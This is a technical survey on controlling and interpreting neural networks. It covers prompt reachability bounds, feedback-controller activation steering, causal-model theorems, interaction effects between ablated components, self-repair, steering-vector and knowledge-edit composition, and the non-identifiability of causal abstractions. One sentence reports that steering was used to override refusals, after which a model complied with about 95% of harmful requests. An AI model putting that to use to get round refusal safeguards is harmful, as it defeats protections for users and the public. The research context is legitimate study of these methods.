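The number of conversations needed follows from a short calculation. Divide the scores into N bands. If random inputs land in some band with probability at least p, the chance of missing it in m conversations is at most (1 − p)ᵐ. The chance of missing any of the N bands is then at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. To keep this below δ, the experimenter needs

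m ≥ log(δ/N) ÷ log(1 − p)

and at least N conversations. With ten bands, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, 104 conversations from one opening are enough. A second theorem gives the number of openings. To find the bands that at least 90% of openings can reach, with suitable limits on error, an experimenter might need 51 openings and 180 conversations from each, or 9,180 in total, for an overall confidence of about 90%. The calculation makes no assumptions about how the model works.

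Cheng and colleagues asked three small language models for a story with a given formality score. If the score was wrong, they told the model what it had produced and whether that was too formal or too informal. Without examples in the prompt, none of the models was fully controllable within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable within that limit, but SmolLM3-3B did not.

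A model that can reach every score may still miss the one requested. Qwen3-4B with examples typically missed by 0.09. A larger Qwen model, with 14 billion weights but no examples, missed by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for scores chosen at random. The models also tended to overshoot the target after feedback. In the equation above, overshooting happens when kg is greater than 1. The operator can fix this by reducing k, but a user who corrects a chatbot in words has no equivalent setting to adjust.

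Results varied widely between tasks. Gemma3-4B was almost perfectly accurate when asked for text of a given length, but poor when asked for a given level of formality. The best image generator tested was typically off by about 3.5 objects when asked for between 0 and 20 objects on a white background. The image generators were worse at placing an object in a given part of the picture.

These guarantees apply only to the inputs, openings and scoring method that the experimenter chose. They also don't cover outputs that random inputs produce with probability below p. That exclusion is reasonable for measuring what ordinary users can get, but much less reassuring about an attacker, who can search for a rare prompt that works, as Bhargava and colleagues did. Because the method doesn't examine internals, it can show that a model can't be made to do something without explaining why.

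### Steering with a feedback controller

A developer with access to a model's activations has more settings to adjust than a user does. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) applies control theory to steering. In a common form of steering, researchers average a layer's activations over two sets of prompts, such as toxic and harmless ones, and push the activations in the direction given by the difference between the averages. The paper treats that difference as an error and each successive layer as another round of correction.

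They show that several existing methods are then proportional controllers, which push in proportion to the current error. Such a controller can leave a permanent error. Suppose that each layer passes on the error it receives, less the correction, and then adds a disturbance of 1:

next error = error − correction + 1

If the correction is half the error, the error settles at 2, because at that point the correction only cancels the new disturbance. An integral controller also uses the sum of past errors, as the feedback rule in the previous example did by adding each correction to the last. Adding a tenth of that sum gives:

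| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | After many layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, proportional only | 10 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 2 |
| Error, with past errors | 10 | 6 | 3 | 0.9 | −0.45 | −1.2 | 0 |

The error now eventually disappears, but first overshoots to about −1.6. To reduce the overshoot, Nguyen and colleagues add a third term that responds to how fast the error is changing. They saw all three patterns in an untrained network with 150 layers. They also prove that the sum of past errors cancels only the part of the disturbance that corrections can reach through the layer. The rest remains, no matter how good the controller is.

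They tested the method on 1,000 prompts that tend to draw toxic text from language models. The table compares it with the strongest proportional method, and uses scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, to check for side effects:

| Model | Steering | Toxic answers | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | None | 4.17% | 53.1 |
| | Proportional | 0.68% | 51.8 |
| | Full controller | 0.51% | 51.3 |
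| Llama3-8B | None | 5.80% | 65.3 |
| | Proportional | 1.21% | 64.2 |
| | Full controller | 0.72% | 64.5 |

Both kinds of steering removed most of the toxic answers and lowered the knowledge test score by a point or two. The full controller's advantage over the proportional one is less certain, because the margins of error Nguyen and colleagues report for the two overlap on both models. When they used the same technique to override refusals instead, Llama3.1-8B complied with about 95% of harmful requests.

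Despite the name, this is feedback only in a limited sense. The controller measures errors on the averages of the training prompts and uses them to set its pushes in advance. It doesn't check what the model is writing for a particular user, so it can't correct an answer that turns toxic in some unforeseen way. That would require a monitor that scores each answer as it appears, and the quality of control would then depend on the monitor.

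### When good performance requires a causal model

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent that performs well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. This result seems to count against the idea that control needs little knowledge.

In their set-up, an agent observes some variables, makes a decision and receives a payoff. Its regret is how far its expected payoff falls short of the best possible. The changes are interventions that set a variable to a value or transform it by a rule that does not depend on the other variables, and random mixtures of these interventions. The agent knows which change has occurred but must decide without practising under the new conditions.

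If the agent's regret is zero under every such change, an observer can work out the causal model from its decisions alone, including the links and probabilities for every variable that influences the payoff. If the regret is small but not zero, the observer can recover an approximate model. Its errors grow in proportion to the regret, and it may miss weak causal links. Conversely, an accurate enough causal model is enough to achieve low regret.

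A simplified bet shows how decisions can reveal probabilities. Suppose that turning on X makes Y happen with probability 0.8, and an agent wins 1 for correctly predicting whether Y happens. An observer who doesn't know this probability announces that they will turn on X with probability q and otherwise prevent Y. Y then happens with probability 0.8q, so as q increases, the best prediction changes from "no" to "yes" at q = 0.625, where 0.8q is one half. If the observer sees the agent change its prediction there, they can calculate 0.5 ÷ 0.625 = 0.8. If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.05, it might change its prediction anywhere between about 0.59 and 0.66, and the observer can conclude only that the probability is between about 0.76 and 0.84. Richens and Everitt's proof uses many such mixtures of interventions to recover the whole model.

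The theorem has three important conditions:

- The decision doesn't affect the environment variables that determine the payoff. A weather forecast meets this condition, because forecasting rain doesn't cause rain.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment. If one decision were always best, an agent could make it without knowing anything.
- The result holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely tuned cases that would have zero probability if someone picked the environment's probabilities at random.

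Someone who controls a network fails to meet the first condition, since the purpose of a prompt or an activation setting is to change the output. Richens and Everitt expect that the theorem can be extended to such cases and consider the condition mainly a way to simplify the proofs, but they don't prove the extension. The third condition is also a problem because a network's layers contain no randomness, so all their probabilities are 0 or 1. Networks therefore belong to a set with zero probability under a random choice, and a result that holds for "almost all" cases may not hold for them.

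The theorem fits a monitor better than a controller. Suppose a program predicts whether a chatbot's answer will be harmful and is scored only on whether it is right. Its prediction doesn't change the answer, so the first condition holds. If the program must stay accurate however someone alters the variables that affect the answer, the theorem gives some reason to think it needs a causal model of those variables, though the difficulty about probabilities of 0 and 1 remains.

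The theorem is consistent with the feedback example. The feedback rule works for any d, and for any g between 0 and 8, but it starts with an error of 7 and needs several rounds to remove it. Richens and Everitt's agent has to do well on its first decision after each change. An operator who can measure and retry needs little causal knowledge, but one who has to be right the first time under many different changes probably needs a lot.

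Successful feedback can also give the operator the knowledge they lacked. The rule settles on u = 3.5 for a target of 10, and on u = 4.5 for a target of 12. Raising u by 1 therefore raised y by 2, so g = 2, and d = 10 − 2 × 3.5 = 3. Richens and Everitt similarly argue that people could extract a causal model from any agent that is capable and robust enough. In both cases, the knowledge may be only implicit in the controller's behaviour until someone works it out.

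Even where the theorem applies, it requires a model of only the variables that influence the payoff, not of everything in the environment. Richens and Everitt also expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to reveal a less complete model. A developer who promises only that a chatbot will refuse certain requests, in English and without outside tools, may therefore need to know much less than one who promises the same in every language and with any tool a user might connect.

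## Whether separately measured effects add up when interventions are combined

To change how a model behaves, a developer will often have to change several components at once, but most experiments change only one. If the separate effects added up, those experiments would be enough to predict the result of any combination. Checking whether they add up is the most direct test of the view that knowledge of a network's internals accumulates.

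Addition can fail completely in a network with only two units. Suppose that both units carry the right answer, which counts as 1, and the output is the larger of the two:

output = max(a, b), with a = b = 1

Suppose either of two units, a and b, is enough to produce an output of 1. Disabling one alone changes nothing, because the other still supplies the answer, but disabling both reduces the output to 0. The separate effects add up to 0, while the joint effect is 1. A researcher who disabled the units only one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

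If the output is the smaller of the two units' values, adding the separate effects instead overestimates the joint effect. Disabling either unit lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each separate effect is 1. Disabling both also lowers it from 1 to 0, so the joint effect is 1, while addition predicts 2.

An interaction effect is the part of a joint effect that the separate effects don't account for. It is +1 when the output equals the larger of the two units' values, and −1 when the output equals the smaller.

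### What patching a single component measures

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that interactions affect even experiments on one component, because the rest of the network acts as the other unit. In one task, GPT-2 Small completes a clean prompt such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". A corrupted prompt has the same wording but uses other names and repeats none of them, so it contains no clue that the answer is Mary. The outcome measured is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John".

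A researcher can patch in either direction. Y(a, b) is the score when the model runs on prompt a and the component's activation comes from prompt b.

natural indirect effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted)

pure indirect effect = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

The natural effect is the loss when one component gets the wrong activation and everything else works normally. The pure effect is the gain when one component gets the right activation and everything else runs on the wrong prompt. (Pearl's original definition of the natural effect matches the pure effect here.) The natural effect equals the pure effect plus an interaction between the component and the rest of the network. Patching from a corrupted run into a clean one, now the usual method, therefore measures the sum of the pure effect and the interaction.

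In the two-unit networks, let the clean prompt set both units to 1 and the corrupted prompt set both to 0. An ordinary sum is included for comparison:

| | Larger of a and b | Smaller of a and b | a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural effect of each unit | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pure effect of each unit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Each unit's interaction with the rest | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Joint effect of both units | 1 | 1 | 2 |
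| Joint effect minus the two natural effects | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues then prove a theorem about patching several components together:

joint effect = sum of the natural effects + an interaction for every subset of two or more components

For a pair of units a and b, the interaction is Y(a patched) + Y(b patched) − Y(both patched) − Y(neither patched). When the output is the larger of the two units' values, the interaction is 1 + 1 − 0 − 1 = 1. The theorem then correctly gives a joint effect of 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, the sum of the two separate effects and the interaction.

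When three units each carry the answer, disabling any two has no effect because the third still supplies it. Every pair therefore has an interaction of 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, and the whole joint effect of 1 comes from the interaction among all three. Someone who had tested every unit and every pair would still wrongly predict that disabling all three does no harm.

The theorem holds for any function, so it doesn't show that interactions in real networks are large. Their size depends on the network and on how large the change is.

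### When interactions are small

Components add their outputs to a running total, called the residual stream, which later layers read. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction between a component and the rest of the network is limited by three quantities:

|interaction| ≤ (change in the component) × (change in the rest) × (greatest curvature)

One change is how far switching prompts moves the component's output, and the other is how far it moves everything else that reaches the same point. Curvature measures how far the later layers' response is from linear.

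Suppose the later layers square the total, which starts at 0, and the switch adds 1 through the component and 2 through the rest. The interaction is 3² − 1² − 2² + 0² = 4. If both changes are half as large, it falls to 1. If the later layers multiply the total by 5 instead of squaring it, the interaction is 15 − 5 − 10 + 0 = 0, and it stays 0 however large the changes are. Even with squaring, the interaction is 0 if the switch leaves either the component or the rest unchanged.

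We should therefore expect the natural and pure effects to agree when the two prompts are nearly the same. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked every attention head by each measure and calculated how well the rankings matched, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship:

| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Making a verb agree with its subject; one word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 Small | 0.996 |
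| Completing the sentence about Mary and John; the names swap places | GPT-2 Small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 Small | 0.603 |
| Choosing a later year to end a period | GPT-2 Small | 0.513 |
| Completing the sentence about Mary and John; all names change | GPT-2 Small | 0.509 |
| The same | GPT-2 Medium | 0.15 |
| Choosing a later year to end a period | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The same model on almost the same task gives 0.919 or 0.509, depending on how the names change. So a researcher who reports that interactions are negligible has shown this only for the prompts they compared.

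The two measures rank the most important heads differently, though small differences that reorder the heads that hardly matter could also contribute to a low correlation. One head that copies the right name to the output has the largest pure effect of all 144, at 2.58, but a natural effect of only 0.29. Another, which helps the model avoid the repeated name, has the largest natural effect, at 1.21, but a pure effect of about −0.02. It is useful only when other heads have detected a repeated name and others can copy the right one.

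Some of the networks researchers use to evaluate their methods have almost no interactions. They are small transformers whose weights come from a handwritten program instead of training. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction above 0.00001 in 99 of 129 such networks. Success on these networks therefore doesn't show that a method can handle interactions, which are the main difficulty in trained networks.

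### Combining heads in GPT-2 Small

Kevin Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads that GPT-2 Small uses to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. If each head either helped or did nothing, patching all 144 heads with activations from the corrupted prompt would do at least as much damage as patching the 26. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the opposite:

| Heads patched | Fall in score |
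|---|---|
| The 26 in the circuit | 4.75 |
| The other 118 | 1.44 |
| All 144, if the effects added up | 6.19 |
| All 144, measured | 3.68 |

The other 118 heads help while the circuit works, since patching them lowers the score by 1.44. Once the circuit has the wrong activations, patching them as well raises the score by about 1.08, so they must have been pushing the model towards the wrong name. On 860 of the 1,000 pairs of prompts, patching the circuit and the other heads together lowered the score less than patching the circuit alone.

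Individual heads interact in several ways. Some form a chain, in which one head detects that a name occurs twice and another uses that information. In one such pair, intervening on the detecting head lowers the score by 1.08, and intervening on the head that uses its output lowers it by 1.21. Intervening on both lowers it by about 1.79 rather than the sum of 2.29, an interaction of −0.50. All 36 pairs of this kind have negative interactions, though some are tiny.

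A head's effect can even change direction. Patching one head that normally hurts performance raises the score by 0.36. But after researchers patch the three "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output, patching the same head lowers the score by 0.24. The single-head result is accurate, but it would mislead anyone who planned to disable the name movers too.

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) tested all 45 pairs among ten heads from the same circuit and found a similar structure. Heads with the same role tended to substitute for each other, while heads with different roles tended to work together. Three heads that seemed almost irrelevant when patched individually contributed substantially in pairs.

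### Self-repair

The two-unit network in which either unit can supply the answer is an extreme case of self-repair. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported that when researchers disable one part of a language model, another part may take over its work, which they named the Hydra effect. Wang and colleagues had already found "backup name movers" in GPT-2 Small, attention heads that do more of the copying when the main name movers are disabled. They found these backups by disabling whole groups of heads, guided by hypotheses about what each group did.

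Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how far the effects of these heads depart from addition. They set the heads' outputs to zero, starting from a score of 2.57:

| Heads disabled | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 main name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The joint effect of all 11 heads is almost twice the sum of their individual effects. Gong and colleagues report that the effects of a random set of the same size are roughly additive, but they give no exact figure. Within each of the two groups, adding the individual effects works fairly well, though it slightly overestimates the damage. Most of the discrepancy comes from combining the groups. Their joint effects are 0.28 and 0.30, which add up to 0.72 less than the 1.30 for all 11 heads.

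They also checked that the backups do the repairing. Disabling the main name movers raises the backups' direct contribution to the right answer from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups' outputs at their original values, which prevents them from compensating, lowers the score by a further 0.57.

Finding an unknown backup is harder, because when tested by itself in the intact model it can look exactly like a component that does nothing. Add a third unit c to the two-unit network, and let it have no effect on the output. Disabling b changes nothing, and neither does disabling c. Only after someone has disabled a does disabling b remove the answer, while disabling c still does nothing. Conditional co-ablation, the method that gives the paper its title, uses this difference:

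1. Disable a candidate head in the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Disable the known main heads, then disable the candidate as well and measure the further change.
3. Rank the candidates by how much their effect has grown.

This takes two runs per candidate plus two shared runs, or 284 runs per prompt for the 141 candidates in GPT-2 Small. The growth in a candidate's effect includes its interactions with every subset of the main heads, so researchers get the total of these interactions without measuring each one.

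In this ranking, a randomly chosen backup comes above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. Of the standard methods that score each head's importance in the intact model, the best reached 67%. Ranking heads by how closely their activity in the intact model follows that of the main heads reached 93%, but disabling the heads it picked matched disabling the known backups less closely. Even conditional co-ablation placed only four of the eight known backups in its top eight on average. The method also depends on starting with the right main heads. When Gong and colleagues started from other sets of three heads, chosen to cause similar damage, the 94% fell to about 40%, worse than chance.

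The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. In twelve tests across four sets of heads, the average rank correlation between the method's scores and the amount of repair each head did was only 0.12. The method therefore seems useful for checking a mechanism that researchers know well, but less reliable for discovering how an unfamiliar one would recover.

Results also depend on how researchers disable a head. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced activations with those from a corrupted prompt instead of zeros, and found that three of the four backups most similar to name movers were no more important after the name movers were disabled than before. An interaction measured with zeros may therefore differ from the one that occurs with another replacement value.

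### Pairs and triples in other models

Language models also contain feed-forward layers, which process each position in the input separately. In *Structure is not mechanism*, Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) studied rows of weights in these layers that produce unusually large activations. In DNABERT-2, a model trained on DNA sequences, disabling one such row raised the model's prediction error by 0.0218, and disabling another raised it by 0.0064. Disabling both raised it by 2.0400, about 72 times the sum of the separate increases.

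They then disabled various combinations of ten rows and tested three ways of predicting the damage on combinations they had held back. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, while 0 is no better than always guessing the average:

| Prediction rule | Rows at half strength | Rows fully disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Add the separately measured effects | −0.02 | – |
| Add effects fitted to data from combinations | 0.52 | 0.58 |
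| Add fitted effects and an interaction for each of the 45 pairs | 0.89 | 0.79 |

At half strength, adding up the separately measured effects predicted the combined effect slightly worse than guessing the average. Including interactions between pairs made the predictions much better, though not perfect. This is encouraging for learning a network's behaviour step by step, because ten rows have only 45 pairs but 1,023 combinations.

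Another case shows how hard it can be to guess an interaction in advance. Three rows in one layer of SmolLM2-1.7B, a small language model, have these effects on its prediction error:

| Rows disabled | Sum of separate increases | Measured increase |
|---|---|---|
| 227 | – | 699% |
| 161 | – | 287% |
| 749 | – | 2% |
| 227 and 161 | 986% | 867% |
| 227 and 749 | 701% | 773% |
| 161 and 749 | 289% | 2% |

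Disabling row 161 alone ruins the model, but disabling the apparently unimportant row 749 as well almost completely restores it. Tzanakakis and colleagues got the same values when they repeated the measurements with separately written code, but they don't know why this happens. They present these cases as proof that such interactions exist and make no claim about how common they are. The rows were chosen for being extreme, so ordinary rows may interact much less.

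In other experiments, the joint effect was usually smaller than the sum of the separate effects. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, disabled features in Geneformer, a model of gene activity in cells. Disabling two features together typically had 74% of the effect that addition predicts, and disabling three had about 59%. Of 5,000 measured effects of disabling three features, only 7 were larger than the sum. Kendiukhov calls this redundancy, but features that back each other up would have joint effects larger than the sum. His result looks more like the network whose output is the smaller unit, where disabling the first unit already does much of the damage. The result comes from only eight groups of three features in one model.

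*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) found the same direction of error in four language models. The separate effects of five heads and the rest of their group added up to well over the effect of the whole group. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) measured interactions between components in different layers that were too large to ignore. Anyone who adds up separate effects should therefore expect errors, and can't assume they will be on the safe side.

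### Combining steering vectors

Researchers disable parts of a network mainly to study it. A developer who wants a chatbot to be both concise and friendly would instead add two steering vectors to its activations, one for each trait.

Two vectors can interfere if their directions overlap, even when the network responds to them additively. *ORBIT* (2026) measured the overlap between several directions using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposites. In one layer, the cosine was −0.45 for "concise" and "expert", and 0.46 for "casual" and "empathetic". If a developer pushes one unit along both "concise" and "expert", the activations move only 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 units in the concise direction. With "casual" and "empathetic", they move 1.46 units in each direction, so both traits are stronger than intended.

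The "expert" vector makes the model less concise even when used alone, so this overlap isn't an interaction effect, and a developer can allow for it by measuring each vector's effect on both traits. True interactions are additional and come from curvature in the later layers. If two vectors are added at the same point, their interaction has the same limit as in patching, with the lengths of the vectors in place of the two changes. Halving both vectors cuts this limit to a quarter, so weak steering should combine more predictably than strong.

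Experiments have had mixed results. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tried several ways of applying two vectors at once, and every one weakened the traits by at least 15%. Often one trait dominated the other, and many answers were somewhat incoherent. However, *SYNC* (2026) describes earlier work in which a sum of vectors preserved several behaviours, and *First-Order Steering* (2026) claims that its own vectors can be combined accurately. *SYNC* also points out that adding many vectors moves the activations a long way, which can damage the model's general use of language. Averaging avoids this, but with two vectors it applies each at only half strength.

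*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) also calls the evidence mixed and says that no earlier study had isolated the cause. The studies used different traits, layers and strengths, so overlapping directions and strong steering could explain much of the disagreement. Until someone separates these factors, developers will have to test each combination they want to use.

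### Combining edits to the weights

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights so that it makes a different factual claim, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Many methods treat part of a layer as a lookup table in which a list of numbers, called a key, represents the subject and the weights turn the key into information about that subject.

A simplified example shows why edits interfere. Suppose that a layer has two weights, both 0, and multiplies each number in the key by the matching weight and adds the results. A developer wants an output of 1 for the key (1, 0) and also for the key (0.6, 0.8). The smallest change to the weights that works for either key alone is the key itself. There are three ways to combine the two edits:

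| Method | Final weights | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate each edit separately and add them | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Make one edit, then calculate the next on the edited model | (1.24, 0.32) | 1.24 | 1 |
| Calculate both edits together | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1 |

Calculating the two edits separately and adding them overshoots on both facts. Making the edits one after the other gets the second fact right but disturbs the first, and the final weights depend on the order. Calculating both edits together satisfies both facts exactly. All three methods would agree if the keys were at right angles.

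The result of real edits also depends on how they are combined. In *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, Schessl (2026) used edits to erase knowledge from small language models, either combining edits prepared in advance or recalculating each one on the already edited model. The final weights from the two methods differed by 61% to 71% of the total size of the edits. Later edits also partly restored knowledge that earlier ones had erased, which would worry a developer who relied on editing to remove dangerous information. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026) found that in models that process both images and text, later edits kept changing the same small set of weights and gradually overwrote earlier ones.

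Whether many edits can coexist depends partly on what researchers measure. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) made 100 edits in a row, and about 99% of the edited facts were still in place afterward. Success on rephrased questions was lower, at 84% or 89.5% depending on the version of the method. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) made 1,000 edits with five pairings of a model and an editing method. Every edit succeeded, but in three pairings the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell to the level of random guessing, which a developer who checked only the edited facts would have missed.

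One way to prevent such damage is to restrict edits to directions that the model's existing knowledge doesn't use. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) explains that this protects the knowledge only approximately, because researchers have to estimate those directions from a limited sample, and the small errors build up over many edits.

Calculating edits together works better, as in the example. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) presents a way to make tens of thousands of edits one at a time and get exactly the same result as calculating them all at once. The method works if the developer takes the keys and targets from the original model. The results may no longer match for methods that edit several layers, because changing an early layer alters the keys that reach later ones. This strongly supports the view that partial knowledge accumulates, at least within one layer, but the edits accumulate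 because the method accounts for the overlap between them.

### When addition is good enough

Adding the separate effects is a reasonable approximation if the changes are small, the prompts being compared are similar, and the components neither feed into each other nor do the same job. Random sets of attention heads often meet the last condition, but developers usually choose components because they contribute to the same behaviour, which makes them more likely to feed into each other or do the same job.

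A small effect measured separately is also weak evidence that a component can be ignored, which matters most when a developer wants to remove a behaviour completely. Disabling one route to a harmful answer may change nothing because a backup takes over. Even if disabling it stops the answer, there may be a backup that the test didn't trigger.

However, a developer doesn't have to know every interaction to control a model. If they plan to disable three particular components, they can test the model with all three disabled, over the inputs that matter, without measuring the interactions separately. Interactions become a serious obstacle when the developer has to search for a combination that works, or predict the effect of one that nobody has tested.

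Grouping components by function can make that search much smaller. The 26 heads in the GPT-2 Small circuit fall into seven groups. There are about 67 million ways to choose which heads to disable, but only 128 ways to choose which groups to disable. In the name-mover experiment, comparing the two groups was enough to reveal most of the interaction among 11 heads.

But groups can hide differences between their members. The eight backups in GPT-2 Small include heads that take over when the name movers fail, heads that don't respond, and the head whose effect changes direction. Wang and colleagues also identified the backups by disabling combinations of heads, so the grouping came partly from the search it is meant to shorten. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that automated tools might group components, but warn that other models may not divide so neatly. In Pythia-2.8B, one of the models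 in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, the group of heads associated with continuing repeated text contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads.

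## Whether interventions single out one account of the internals

Testing more combinations of components eliminates accounts that predict the wrong results, but it may leave several that predict every result correctly. Identifiability is the question of whether the available evidence singles out one answer or fits several equally well. If several accounts always remain, a pessimist can argue that more experiments never bring us closer to a complete account. An optimist can reply that the remaining accounts differ only in ways that don't matter to an operator. Who is right depends on how those accounts differ.

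### Several circuits and several algorithms for one network

In the earlier example, three units each carry the right answer, and any one of them is enough to produce it. Researchers often judge a proposed circuit by its faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the whole network's behaviour when everything outside it is disabled. Each unit passes this test perfectly on its own, as do each pair and all three together, so there are seven perfectly faithful circuits. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves three, and faithfulness gives no reason to choose among them.

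In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed that trained networks have the same problem. According to Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Méloux's group found that several algorithms can fit one network and that one algorithm can fit several parts of it. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, point out that neither of the usual methods is guaranteed to lead to a single answer, whether researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network or find a circuit first and then work out what it does.

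Two accounts can also look like rivals when they describe the same facts with different variables. Geiger and colleagues give an example with four on/off inputs in two pairs, where the output is 1 if both pairs match or if neither does:

| | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| First variable | B₁: does the first pair match? | D₁: does the first pair match? |
| Second variable | B₂: does the second pair match? | D₂: the final answer, worked out from all four inputs |
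| Output | 1 if B₁ = B₂ | A copy of D₂ |

In the first account, changing B₁ alone flips the output, while in the second, changing D₁ alone has no effect on it. These claims are consistent because B₂ is 1 exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal, so changing D₁ while holding D₂ fixed changes both B₁ and B₂. The first account also predicts that changing both leaves the output the same. The accounts agree about every result and differ only in which changes they treat as basic. A researcher who can change one physical part at a time has a practical reason to prefer the account whose variables match those parts.

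### Why a flexible enough map fits any algorithm

A more serious problem comes from the alignment map, which links activations to the values of high-level variables. Most researchers allow only simple maps, such as rotations, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function of each layer's activations, then under five assumptions, every algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. The proof covers swaps of activations between runs, the interventions researchers usually test.

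A made-up network shows how this is possible. It adds three whole numbers from 1 to 10, and one of its layers has two activations:

t = x + y + z,  u = 10,000x + 100y + z

answer = t, rounded to the nearest whole number

The activation u is a code for the input. For (1, 2, 3) it is 10203. The later layers ignore it. Now take a strange algorithm for the same task:

P = x − z,  answer = P + y + 2z

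This gives the right total for every input, but nothing in the network calculates x − z. Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 1), so P is 3 for the source. If we take P from the source and everything else from the base, the algorithm predicts 3 + 2 + 6 = 11.

The map turns t and u into two new numbers, p and q, where p stands for P. Someone can build it as follows:

1. For an ordinary run, make both p and q equal to the input's code. The base becomes (10203, 10203) and the source becomes (40501, 40501). Since the code reveals x and z, p is enough to work out P.
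2. Swap p. The base becomes (40501, 10203). In ordinary runs the two codes are always the same, so the map can still translate this pair into any activations that it hasn't already used.
3. Work out the algorithm's prediction from the two codes, and pick unused activations that produce it. In this case, t = 11 and u = 40501010203 will do.

The network then answers 11, as the algorithm predicts. The same method works for every base and source, and giving each pair its own value of u keeps the map reversible. No swap along straight directions could do this for every pair. The swaps succeed because whoever built the map worked out the answer to each one in advance and stored it in the map, and the network only converts a t of 11 into the answer 11.

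Each of the five assumptions corresponds to something in the example:

| Assumption | In the example |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs can be listed one by one | There are always enough unused activations for the swaps |
| Different inputs give different activations in every layer | u identifies the input |
| In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output | Setting t to 11 gives 11 |
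| The network has enough layers and units for the algorithm's variables, with at least one unit to spare in each layer | q keeps a record of the base |
| The network solves the task | Without a swap, the answer is right |

These assumptions are reasonable for language models, though they may not hold exactly. The first holds because all possible texts can be listed. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly meets the second if it stores numbers with unlimited precision. The third may fail because some models can't produce every word in their vocabulary.

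### Maps that work on untrained networks

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that training could find it. Sutter and colleagues tried to find such maps by training small reversible neural networks.

They began with the hierarchical equality task, in which a network compares two pairs of items and then compares the results. Their trained networks answered more than 99% of questions correctly. With linear maps, the interchange intervention accuracy for the obvious algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that the network no longer keeps the two comparisons separate there. With flexible maps, the accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. A claim about where a network stores a variable can therefore depend on the map. In an untrained network with random weights, accuracy with the most flexible map was still over 80%.

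One algorithm, which copies the first item into a variable and works out everything else in one step, didn't fit. No kind of map scored much more than 50% on it, roughly what guessing would achieve on a true-or-false question. A flexible map trained on only 1,000 examples scored over 99% on those examples, but with 1.28 million it never passed 55%, even on its training examples. The researchers concluded that the map was probably too small to store the complicated function that the proof requires.

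The second task was completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm's one internal variable records whether the two names come in the same order in both parts of the sentence. The researchers tested Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million weights, and only those with 160 million or more learned the task. With random weights, models of every size gave the predicted answer after 100% of the swaps. The two smallest models could also be aligned with the algorithm after full training, though less accurately. Neither the models with random weights nor the two smallest trained ones could do the task, so presumably the map was solving it for them. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes that the network can do the task.

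The largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. A flexible map with eight layers was nearly perfect at every stage, even before training, so we can't use its score to tell what the model had learned. The accuracy of a straight map rose roughly as the model's own performance improved. This suggests that straight maps detect something the model learns, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument. They also found that a straight map sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so even it may have partly learned the task itself.

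### Which maps should count

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, but unrestricted maps can fit the network to any algorithm. Researchers have no agreed way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity.

Researchers who train probes faced the same problem years ago, because a powerful enough probe can memorize the facts it is supposed to find in the activations. They proposed correcting for how much a probe can memorize or penalizing complicated probes, but never agreed on a solution.

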